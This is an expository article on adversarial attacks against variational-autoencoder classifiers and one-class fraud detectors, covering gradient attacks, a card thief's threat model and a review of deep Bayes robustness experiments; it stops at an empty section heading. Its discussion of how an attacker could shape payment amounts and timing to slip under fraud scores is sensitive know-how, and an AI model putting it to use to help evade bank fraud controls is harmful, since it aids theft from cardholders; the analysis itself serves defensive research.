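# Adversarial attacks on variational-autoencoder classifiers and one-class fraud detectors

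## Fraud detectors, variational autoencoders and the attacker's position

Payment fraud detection means finding the few payments, among all those a bank or card processor handles each day, that a thief has made with someone else's card or account. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) puts fraud on cards from the Single Euro Payments Area at 1.8 billion euros for 2018. Investigators cannot read millions of payments, so software scores each one and sends only the most suspicious to a person. Older systems relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, but much of this software now uses machine learning, which fits a model to past payments.

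A thief who controls the amount and time of a payment can try to choose values that produce a low fraud score. Adversarial machine learning studies such manipulation, and much of its work concerns image classifiers. It also applies to two kinds of model used to detect payment fraud. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that encodes an input as a distribution over a short hidden code and decodes that code back into the input. A one-class detector learns from normal data alone and flags whatever looks unlike it. The categories overlap because a VAE trained only on genuine payments can serve as a one-class detector.

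### One payment, from raw fields to a decision

*Baseline feature transformation*, part of the open online Fraud Detection Handbook, uses simulated transactions. In one of them, customer 0 spends 27.90 at terminal 2746 at 15:11 on 30 September 2018. The raw record consists mainly of a transaction number, a time, two identifiers and an amount. The identifiers are labels rather than quantities (terminal 3548 is not "larger" than terminal 3547 in any useful sense), so a model can learn little from them directly.

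The handbook therefore derives 14 new features. The time yields a weekend flag, which is 1 because the day was a Sunday, and a night flag, which is 0. The customer number yields six features, which are the number of payments the customer made in the last 1, 7 and 30 days and the average amount in each window. For this payment, the values are 9 payments averaging 61.60, 31 averaging 57.98, and 91 averaging 61.51. The terminal number yields six more, which are the number of payments at that terminal and the share that turned out to be fraudulent, again over three windows. The terminal windows end a week before the payment because a fraud label arrives only after an investigation or a complaint. Features that summarise past transactions in this way are called aggregated features.

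A customer's averages include the current payment, so changing the amount also changes the averages. If customer 0 had spent 127.90 instead of 27.90, the one-day average would have been 72.71 and the thirty-day average 62.61. The pixels of an image are not really constrained in this way.

Aggregated features help because it is close to impossible to tell a fraud from a genuine payment using raw information alone, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding 13 aggregated features raised the PR-AUC of a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) from 0.163 to 0.219 on a real data set of over 30 million transactions. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks rare frauds above genuine records.

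In the system that *ARMS* (2020) describes, a model turns a payment's features into a score between 0 and 1, typically an estimate of the probability of fraud. A list of rules then accepts the payment, raises an alert or declines it. A rule may use the score (accept if it is below 0.5, for example) or the features themselves (alert if the amount is above a risky level, whatever the score). Several rules can fire at once with contradictory actions, so the rules need priorities. An attacker who brings the score below its threshold may therefore still fail to get the payment through.

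The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* lists five layers of control, which run at different times. Checks at the terminal and blocking rules run within milliseconds, before authorisation. Scoring rules and the machine-learning model run slightly later, and can block the card against further fraud. Human investigators come last. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar division, in which the real-time stage has about a hundred milliseconds and favours precision over recall because blocking a genuine customer is a nuisance. Much fraud therefore gets past the real-time stage, and the later stage has to catch it.

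### Training on normal payments alone

The usual approach is supervised learning, which trains a classifier on past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent. This is difficult because frauds are rare, typically well under 1% of transactions, and their labels arrive late. On a real detection system, Nguyen and colleagues found that investigators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. If a firm retrains its model tonight, most of the past day's frauds and some from earlier in the week will still be labelled genuine because the firm has yet to confirm them.

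One-class training avoids the shortage of fraud examples by using only genuine payments. *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that discards the known frauds, keeps the records with label 0, and characterises the distribution p(x | y = 0) of genuine payments. Class imbalance does no harm because training uses only one class. The method should also cope with new kinds of fraud, provided that genuine behaviour stays the same. Since nearly all payments are genuine, a firm may train on recent payments without waiting for labels, although this lets a few frauds into the training set.

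Thimonier and colleagues compared LightGBM, a supervised ensemble of decision trees, with anomaly-detection methods on online card payments from a major French bank. LightGBM beat all of those methods and caught most of the frauds they caught, but its performance fell more over time. Trained on payments from 2018, it had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 21.5% on held-out 2018 payments in one country and 0.7% on payments from 2020 onwards. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, also describe fraud detection as mainly supervised, because unsupervised methods struggle to cover every legitimate pattern of spending. One-class detectors therefore seem to be a supplement to supervised models, or a stopgap where labels are missing, and a successful attack on one is weak evidence about a bank's supervised model.

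Four designs recur in the literature, and each attaches an anomaly score to a record x.

- A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) uses a kernel to map records into a high-dimensional space and fits a boundary there that encloses most of the training data. The score grows as a record moves outside the boundary.
- An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which splits the data at random values of random features. An odd record ends up alone after few splits, so a short average path gives a high score.
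- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a record with the density around its nearest neighbours. A record in a much sparser spot than its neighbours scores high.
- An autoencoder squeezes x through a narrow layer and rebuilds a copy x̂. Its usual score is the reconstruction error, s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) describes a recent example, an autoencoder that compresses each record to a latent code of eight numbers and was trained only on non-laundering transactions. Nahimana and Gaba set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of reconstruction error on held-out normal records, so about 50 in every 10,000 normal transactions would raise an alert. To compare detectors, they used a much stricter threshold of about one alert per 10,000 transactions. The autoencoder then caught 2.5% of the laundering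 with a precision of 27%, LOF caught 1.4% with a precision of 16%, and the isolation forest caught almost none. LightGBM did better than all three, catching 3.8% with a precision of 89% and half as many alerts. Because the data are synthetic and laundering differs from card theft, the study is better evidence of how people build such detectors than of how well they would perform at a bank.

*Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets the threshold at the largest reconstruction error in the most recent training data, rather than at a percentile. A single odd training record can therefore determine the threshold, whereas a percentile depends on the bulk of the data.

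Reconstruction error can also fail without an attacker. A detector that relies on it assumes that a network trained on normal records will rebuild abnormal ones badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild a record that lies far from all the training data. For example, suppose the detector uses two features, the payment amount and the customer's thirty-day average, and genuine payments lie near the line where the two are equal. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code learns that line and projects every record onto it. A payment of 50 against an average of 50 gets an error of zero, and so does a payment of 50,000 against an average of 50,000, even if no customer in the training data came near such sums. An attacker can therefore evade this score with any record that the decoder rebuilds well, even one that doesn't resemble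 a genuine payment.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE puts a probability model where the plain autoencoder has only a copying error. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, start from an account of how the data arise. First a short latent code z comes from a fixed distribution, the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Then a neural network, the decoder, turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over records. The probability of a record is the average over all possible codes:

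p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

With a neural-network decoder nobody can compute this integral exactly, nor the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced a given x. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder q(z|x), to approximate the posterior. For each record it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of the code. The following identity then holds, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another that is never negative:

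log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The divergence in the upper line cannot be negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed the log-probability of the record. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the gap between the two the tightness of the bound. The gap shrinks as the encoder more closely matches the true posterior. Training raises the ELBO across the data set.

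The reconstruction term, E_q[log p(x|z)], is the average log-probability of x under the decoder, taken over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed variance v, log p(x|z) equals −‖x − x̂‖²/(2v) plus a constant, which is the plain autoencoder's squared error, negated and scaled, up to that constant. For binary features, Kingma and Welling use a Bernoulli distribution instead.

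KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) keeps the codes near the prior. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior it has a closed form:

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The KL term is zero for a one-number code with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and rises to 4.5 if the mean moves to 3. Without this term, training could scatter the codes anywhere and shrink their variances towards zero, which would make the VAE more like an ordinary autoencoder.

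Kingma and Welling make the whole objective differentiable by writing the random code as z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Gradients can then pass through the sampling step to the encoder's parameters. They can also pass back to the input, so anyone who has the model can compute how its score changes with each feature of the record.

There are at least three ways to turn a VAE into a detector. The most direct is to use −ELBO(x) as the anomaly score. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes the general approach of fitting normal behaviour through the ELBO and then setting a threshold. Other detectors drop the KL term after training. For example, *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* trains with both terms but scores by reconstruction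 error alone. A third option is to weight the terms separately. *AutoGraphAD* (2025), a detector for network traffic, adds up reconstruction errors and the KL term with weights that the user sets.

The choice of score affects what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the detector passes every record with −ELBO(x) ≤ τ. Because the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x), each record that passes must satisfy log p(x) ≥ −τ under the model. A fraudulent record that passes therefore lies in a region to which the fitted model assigns high probability, and looseness in the bound cannot explain why it passed. A loose bound instead gives genuine records scores that are too high. Reconstruction error alone does not guarantee that a passing record has high probability, because a record whose code is far out in the tail of the prior, where normal data never go, can still pass if the decoder copies it well.

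If labels are available, a VAE can also classify an input by comparing how probable it is under each class, as in the deep Bayes design of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma.

### The vocabulary of attacks

The standard terms come from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goals and capabilities, and what the attacker knows. Evasion happens when the model is in use. The attacker changes an input x into an adversarial example x′, which resembles the original by some measure of distance but gets a different prediction. The difference x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training records so that the finished model misjudges later inputs. Lunghi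 and colleagues (2023) considered evasion the more pressing danger for fraud detection, arguing that even many fraudsters together would find it hard to inject enough transactions to sway a model that learns from a processor's daily volume. But they also noted that systems that keep retraining may give the newest data disproportionate influence.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. Few fraudsters know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues justify the assumption as a way to test against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it, as white-box. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs, which may be numerical scores or only final decisions. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows how the system computes its features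 but not the model's weights. An attacker without access to the parameters can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same attack will work on the target.

Most white-box methods follow the gradient. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss on input x with true label y, so that a higher loss means a worse prediction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that raises the loss:

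x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Every feature moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the permitted region:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x,  x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π returns the nearest point within distance ε of the original x. If the distance is the largest change to any single feature, this simply means clipping each feature to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. PGD is usually the stronger of the two because it recomputes the gradient as it goes, whereas FGSM treats the loss as if it were a straight slope. Against an anomaly detector the attacker wants the score s to fall, so the step becomes

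x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓ s(x⁽ᵗ⁾)) )

and the attack succeeds once s drops to the threshold.

A linear score shows why small changes can add up. Let s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and ε = 0.1. One signed step of size ε lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, more than changing any one feature by ε could. An image has thousands of pixels to change, while a payment has a few dozen features, most of which the attacker cannot change. If x₁ is fixed, the largest possible reduction falls to 0.15. Researchers express such limits with a mutability mask, which lists the features they assume the attacker can change, and multiply the step by zero for all other features.

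Even with the mask, a signed step of 0.1 can produce an invalid record, such as one whose card is nine-tenths one type and one-tenth another, or whose averages contradict the amount. Vassilev and colleagues report the same problem in network security, where attacks from continuous domains such as images produced examples that could not exist. Producing a feasible example, one that still obeys the rules of the data, takes additional work.

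Some detectors have no useful gradient. An isolation forest's score is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an attack. An evaluator who tried only PGD would record no successful attacks and might call the detector robust. This problem is called gradient masking. Adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker may find them with a substitute model or by trial and error.

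There is less research on attacks against models trained without labels than on attacks against classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Mohus and Li (2023) reviewed 86 papers and found that adversarial examples were the usual attack on autoencoders, that poisoning worked against most types of unsupervised model, and that there were few defences except those for protecting private data.

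### What a card thief can see, change and afford

Much of this vocabulary grew up around images, and fraud strains it. The clearest account of the difference is the threat model of Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, which splits a transaction into three parts:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The attacker controls x_c, knows x_k but cannot change it, and does not know x_u. In customer 0's payment, a thief with the card could set the amount and the hour, which belong to x_c. Fixed properties of the card, such as its number, belong to x_k. The nine payments in the last day, their average, and the recent fraud rate at terminal 2746 belong to x_u. The thief influences some of these unknown features, because the amount feeds into the averages, but cannot work out their final values without the card's history. An attacker normally controls every pixel in an image attack, but here the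 thief must choose x_c so that the payment passes whatever x_u turns out to be.

How much an attacker knows is debatable. The older security maxim is to assume that secrets leak, and some earlier attacks on fraud detectors required malware on the victim's device to read past transactions. Lunghi and colleagues argue that infecting devices is much harder than stealing card details and would not scale. They assume the attacker knows the system's general design and how it computes features, but not the weights, which change with retraining, or the aggregated values for a particular card. This assumption rests more on the economics of crime than on mathematics, and a bank that worries about insiders, or about a few very valuable accounts, could reasonably assume the attacker knows more.

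Invisibility matters far less in fraud detection than it does for images. An image perturbation has to be small so that a person looking at the picture notices nothing odd. Investigators look at only the few payments that the system has already marked as suspicious, so generally nobody at the bank will see a fraud with a low score. The thief does not even need a genuine starting record to stay close to. A limit ε on the size of the change can still be useful in an experiment, but it no longer represents a constraint on a real attacker, who only has to keep the payment feasible. The cardholder may still report a payment weeks later. By then the money has usually gone, though the card and its label will both change.

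An attacker on an image classifier can test queries in private, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Against a payment system, every query is an actual payment attempt that returns little more than accepted or declined, and the attacker may lose the card after a decline. Lunghi and colleagues model this with a fixed number of rounds and count the frauds that succeed across all of them, so time spent exploring reduces the proceeds. In their 2023 paper, they add that even an acceptance is ambiguous, because an investigator may block the card days later over a payment that went through. Repeated attempts also change the target, because each accepted payment enters the card's history and shifts the aggregated features for the next payment.

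The delay figures from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an attacker's budget of attempts is not always tight. More than 90% of compromised cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, by which time only about 30% had been blocked. Some of those payments will have come from the rightful owner, but many followed almost at once, which fits the experts' view that thieves use a card quickly and repeatedly while it still works. How many cards a thief gets, and how many attempts per card, are therefore empirical questions, and anyone testing robustness has to state the numbers they assume. Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that a bank that underrates the attacker leaves itself open to attack, while one that overrates the attacker loses accuracy to an unnecessary defence, which means more false alarms or more undetected ordinary fraud.

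## How a variational autoencoder classifies, and why robustness was expected

There are two ways to build a classifier from a VAE, and the argument for robustness applies only to the second. In the first, simpler design, the encoder turns a record into a latent code and an ordinary classifier predicts the label from that code. The second, a generative classifier, models how each class produces records and picks the label under which the record is most probable.

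*Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) described an early version of each. Its model M1 trains a VAE without labels and then fits a standard classifier, such as a support vector machine, to the codes. Its model M2 feeds the label into the decoder along with the code, making the label part of the generative model. But M2 predicts labels at test time with a separate network q(y|x), which has the form of an ordinary classifier, so including the label in the generative model does not guarantee that a classifier predicts by comparing the input's probability under each label.

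In *Fraud Is Not Just Rarity* (2026), Giusti, Casu and colleagues apply the simpler design to a public set of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. They train a VAE together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real records from the decoder's copies, and attach a classifier to the encoder. The classifier receives only the encoder's mean μ, which has two coordinates. In their preferred version, the classifier stores one point, or prototype, per class and favours the class whose prototype is nearer to μ, as measured by a weighted squared distance.

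The decoder plays no part in that decision, so nothing in it measures whether the record is plausible. Suppose the genuine prototype sits at (0, 0), the fraud prototype at (4, 0), and the distance is the plain squared one. A record with the code (−40, 0) has squared distances of 1,600 and 1,936, and the classifier calls it genuine with near certainty, although its code lies ten times as far from the genuine prototype as the two prototypes lie from each other. (The F1 score of 93.74% that Giusti and colleagues report belongs to a different model, a tree ensemble trained on data that included 100 synthetic frauds, so it doesn't measure how well the latent classifier works.)

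### Deep Bayes step by step

The best-known generative classifier is naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. For payments, this would mean that the amount of a genuine payment says nothing about the customer's average amount, which is plainly false. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the independence assumption with a VAE and called the result deep Bayes. It applies Bayes' rule to the joint probability of the input x and each candidate label y_c:

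p(y_c|x) = p(x, y_c) / Σⱼ p(x, yⱼ)

This is the same as applying a softmax to the values log p(x, y_c). A softmax exponentiates a set of numbers and scales them to sum to one. An ordinary neural classifier also ends in a softmax, whose inputs are called logits. In deep Bayes, each logit is defined as a log-probability.

The joint distribution of input, code and label can factorise in several ways, and Li and colleagues compared seven:

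- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)
- GFY: p_D(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)
- GBY: p_D(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)
- DFX: p_D(x) p(z|x) p(y|z, x)
- DFZ: p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z, x)
- DBX: p_D(x) p(z|x) p(y|z)

The subscript D marks a distribution taken from the data, so p_D(y) is the observed frequency of each label. The first letter of a model's name is G for generative or D for discriminative. The second is F for fully connected or B for bottleneck, which means the input and the label are linked only through the code. The last letter is the variable that comes first.

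In DFX and DBX, the factor p_D(x) is the same for every candidate label and cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the prediction does not depend on how probable the input is. DFZ is intermediate because it models the input but predicts the label with a network that also takes x directly. In the four G models, the probability of the input can affect the label, though less obviously in GBZ. There, p(x|z) is the same for all labels once the code is fixed, so the reconstruction can favour one label over another only because the encoder produces different codes for different labels.

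Training maximises the ELBO, now with the label included:

ELBO(x, y) = E_q[log p(x, z, y) − log q(z|x, y)]

The encoder q(z|x, y) takes the label as an input. At test time the label is unknown, so the classifier tries each one in turn. For label y_c it draws K codes from q(z|x, y_c) and computes

log p(x, y_c) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y_c) / q(zₖ|x, y_c) ]

This is importance sampling. The encoder supplies codes that probably explain the input, and dividing by q corrects for drawing them from the encoder. Suppose K = 2 and a fraud model has two labels. If the two ratios are 0.004 and 0.002 for "genuine", their average is 0.003. If they are 0.0005 and 0.0015 for "fraud", their average is 0.001. The softmax then gives "genuine" a probability of 0.003/0.004, or 75%.

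Li and colleagues used K = 10, so classifying one handwritten digit takes 100 codes, ten for each of ten labels. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the computation a generative classifier needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. This is a small problem for fraud detection, which has only two classes. *An Anomaly Detection System Based on Generative Classifiers for Controller Area Network* (2024) extends the approach beyond images, applying Bayes' rule with a VAE to traffic on a vehicle's internal network.

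### What rare fraud does to Bayes' rule

Image benchmarks usually have classes of similar size, and generative classifiers commonly assume a uniform prior over labels, which then drops out of the comparison. Fraud data are nothing like this. In log form, Bayes' rule for two classes is

log [p(genuine|x) / p(fraud|x)] = log [p(x|genuine) / p(x|fraud)] + log [p(genuine) / p(fraud)]

Fraud makes up 0.17% of the data of Giusti and colleagues. For a model that uses this observed label frequency, the last term is ln(99.83/0.17), or about 6.4. A record must therefore be 587 times as probable under the fraud model as under the genuine model for the two labels to be equally probable. A record that is 100 times as probable under the fraud model gets a fraud probability of only about 15%.

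The observed prior helps the attacker. Suppose that, before the prior is applied, a fraudulent payment has a log-probability lead of 8 for fraud. To change the label, the attacker would have to remove that whole lead under a uniform prior, but only 1.6 of it under the observed prior.

A bank can move the decision point. If a missed fraud costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a payment once the lead for fraud exceeds ln(587/100), about 1.8. This produces more false alarms but doesn't change ranking measures such as PR-AUC, because a constant shift keeps the records in the same order. The correction is easy in GFY and GBY, where the label frequency is an explicit factor. In GFZ and GBZ, the network p(y|z) learns the frequency during training, so removing it would first require averaging p(y|z) over the codes.

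The rarity of fraud also affects the first term. The training split of Giusti and colleagues contains 227,452 genuine payments and 394 frauds, and 394 is very few examples from which to learn a density. A generative classifier trained on such data would compare a fairly well-supported density estimate for genuine payments with a poor one for fraud.

### Three rules for rejecting an input

Deep Bayes can also reject an input instead of classifying it. Li and colleagues proposed three tests for this, each of which rejects the input if some statistic is more than α standard deviations above its mean on the training data.

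Marginal detection rejects x if −log p(x) exceeds the threshold, where p(x) is the sum of p(x, y_c) over the labels. It targets inputs that are improbable under every class. Logit detection applies the same test to −log p(x, y) for the predicted label y, with a separate threshold for each class. It therefore also catches inputs that are plausible in general but unusual for their predicted class.

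KL detection uses the classifier's output probabilities instead. It stores the average probability vector of the training inputs in each class, and rejects a new input if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that average to the new vector is too large. If genuine payments average (0.99, 0.01), a payment with (0.6, 0.4) has a divergence of about 0.46, while one with (0.999, 0.001) has only about 0.01. In this example, uncertain predictions are much easier to detect than overconfident ones. KL detection works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, whereas the other two tests need a generative model.

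In the main experiments, the thresholds rejected 5% of clean training inputs. That rate may be tolerable in a study of images, but on the card data it would mean about 14,200 false alarms on genuine payments, compared with 492 frauds. A bank would need a threshold that rejects far fewer genuine payments, and that threshold would also catch fewer attacks.

### The off-manifold argument

Almost all possible 784-pixel images look like noise. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space of such images. Researchers picture this part as a thin curved surface and call it the data manifold. An attack that follows a classifier's gradient is not constrained to this surface. According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial inputs lie away from it. If so, a good model of the data should give them a low probability.

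Li and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog". Under a perfect generative model, either the picture has become ambiguous, or log p(x, dog) is much lower than it is for real dogs. KL detection should reject the ambiguous picture, and logit detection the unlikely one. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary classifier with a separate generative model as a filter, because the two may rely on different features, whereas deep Bayes uses the same density to label and reject inputs.

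The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Adversarial inputs must actually lie off the manifold of the class they are mistaken for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gilmer and colleagues had already challenged this in 2018, using an artificial task with points on spheres.
- The density model must be accurate between and beyond the training data, which is where an attacker will search. Training rewards high probability on the observed records and constrains the rest of the space only indirectly.
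- The computed score must be close to the model's true log-probability, although it comes from ten random codes.
- The features of an input must settle its true label. A picture that looks exactly like a dog is a picture of a dog, but a payment is fraudulent because of who made it. A thief who spends 27.90 at a shop that the cardholder often uses may produce a record that lies squarely among the genuine ones.

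Card fraud breaks the last assumption most clearly. Even a perfect density model would give the thief's record a high probability under "genuine", which is correct under Bayes' rule given the record's features. None of the three rejection rules would reject the record either. For fraud, then, the off-manifold argument applies at best to attacks that leave a record looking unusual.

The assumption that the model learns an accurate density had problems even on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on one image collection and measured the likelihood of another. Their main model was Glow, which computes its likelihood exactly, so a loose bound cannot explain the results. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.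 The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, this is a gap of about 3,300 bits in favour of images unlike anything in training. The same happened with VAEs, and with models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

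Two later papers offer explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) finds that likelihood falls as images become more complex, so simple images receive high likelihoods whatever they depict. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues argue that normal data need not lie where the density is highest. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions peaks at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie about 28 units away. An input at the origin would have a higher density than any normal sample, even though it would be very unusual.

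Marginal and logit detection, as Li and colleagues used them, reject only inputs whose probability is too low, so this kind of outlier passes. Li and colleagues knew of the problem and suggested a second threshold to reject inputs whose probability is too high, but left it to future work. The effect on the predicted label is less clear. A bias that raises log p(x, y) equally for every class cancels when the classes are compared, so a classifier could rank the labels correctly even with a distorted density. But these outliers were images from other collections, whereas an attacker can search for inputs on which the model's errors differ between classes.

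### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested the seven designs on two image tasks. They also tested a Bayesian neural network, which here means an ordinary classifier that switches units off at random and averages the results. One task was MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with 10,000 test images. The other was telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10, where they attacked only the 1,577 images that all the models had classified correctly. They avoided the full ten-class CIFAR-10 for the fully generative models partly because GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of its clean images correctly, a sign that the densities were poor for natural photographs.

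In the main tests, the attacker had white-box access to the classifier but did not know about the rejection rules. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01. The table gives accuracy on MNIST after PGD, where ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel.

| Model | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 86.7% | 37.7% | 7.7% |
| GFY | 79.7% | 27.4% | 5.6% |
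| GBZ | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% |
| GBY | 86.7% | 35.9% | 9.0% |
| DFX | 47.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| DFZ | 49.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DBX | 58.0% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Bayesian network | 83.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% |

The generative models did better overall, and GBZ did best, but the advantage depended on ε. At ε = 0.1, the Bayesian network was about as accurate as the generative group, and at 0.3, every model except GBZ fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. The gap was wider on aeroplanes and frogs. At ε = 0.05, GBZ kept 83.9% accuracy and the other generative models about 68%, while the Bayesian network fell to 19.7% and the three D models to under 5%.

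A different attack on MNIST, which minimises the total squared change, gave some support to the off-manifold argument. Many of its successes against generative models were digits that had become ambiguous to humans, such as a 4 that had begun to look like a 9. In these cases, the attack had arguably changed the digit's true label.

Detection worked much better on digits than on photographs. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, logit detection caught 91.5% to 99.3% of the successful PGD attacks on the generative models. On aeroplanes and frogs at ε = 0.1, it caught only 7.8% to 17.0%, compared with the 5% of clean images it was set to reject. Most of these adversarial photographs were therefore not improbable under the model. Li and colleagues blamed the squared pixel error in the likelihood, which suits natural images poorly.

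They then tried an adaptive attack that accounted for the random codes and penalised detection, with a weight λ on the penalty. For GBZ on MNIST at ε = 0.2, with logit detection, λ = 0 gave 35.5% accuracy and a 90.7% detection rate, while λ = 10 gave 90.5% accuracy and an 11.5% detection rate. They concluded that an attacker could not defeat the classifier and the detector together. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because at λ = 1 accuracy was 71.2% and the detector caught 22.4% of the successful attacks, so about 22% of all images (0.288 × 0.776) fooled the classifier and escaped detection, compared with about 14% for the original attack, which ignored the detector.

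The defence did worse on photographs. Under the adaptive attack with ε = 0.1, GBZ kept about 60% accuracy and detected 6% of the successful attacks, while GBY kept about 30% accuracy and detected 1%. Roughly 38% of images therefore fooled GBZ's classifier and escaped its detector, compared with 69% for GBY. Li and colleagues conjectured that the attack had found a "hole" in the density near the model's manifold.

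For the full ten-class CIFAR-10, the generative classifier took features from VGG16, a pretrained image network, as input instead of pixels. Clean accuracy rose to around 90%, and the combined models resisted attack much better than VGG16 alone. But the classifier now modelled the density of VGG16's features, so the off-manifold argument also required those features to be hard to manipulate.

### Why the authors ruled out gradient masking

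Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running attacks that do not use the model's gradient. If masking explained the apparent robustness, these attacks should succeed where PGD fails.

One of them was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a black-box attack that uses only the logits. It estimates the gradient by shifting the input slightly in random directions and recording how the logits change, using 2,000 samples per estimate. On 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, PGD left GBZ with 29.7% accuracy and the other generative models with 2.3% to 7.4%. SPSA left accuracies of 55.9% to 79.0%. On images of aeroplanes and frogs at ε = 0.05, SPSA had little effect, and all four models kept accuracies above 95%.

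They also trained substitute models. In the black-box version, the attacker labelled 64,000 inputs by querying the MNIST classifier, then trained an ordinary convolutional network on them. PGD examples made on that substitute left the generative models with 56% to 69% accuracy at ε = 0.3, again far above their accuracy under white-box attack. Because attacks using the exact gradient were the strongest, Li and colleagues judged gradient masking an unlikely explanation.

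The comparison shows that the gradients carried some information, but not that PGD used them well. SPSA had to estimate small differences between scores that vary with the random codes, which may have hurt it more than it hurt PGD. The substitute, a convolutional network, was also a poor match for its target, and an attacker with a generative substitute might have done considerably better. In a separate test at ε = 0.3, adversarial digits made on GBY cut the accuracy of GFZ to 24.4%, while those made on the discriminative DFX left it at 66.5%.

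Other results in the same paper suggest that PGD was a weak attack on GBZ in particular. Adding momentum, with the same number and size of steps, cut GBZ's accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 32.5% to 5.6%, which removed its lead over the other generative models. Accounting for the random codes in the attack cut its accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 57.4% to 35.5%. If modest changes to the attack make this much difference, GBZ's accuracy under the original PGD mainly reflects the weakness of that attack. Li and colleagues did not claim robustness to all attacks, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one that defeats GBZ.

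## How the deep Bayes classifier was broken, and what later generative classifiers show

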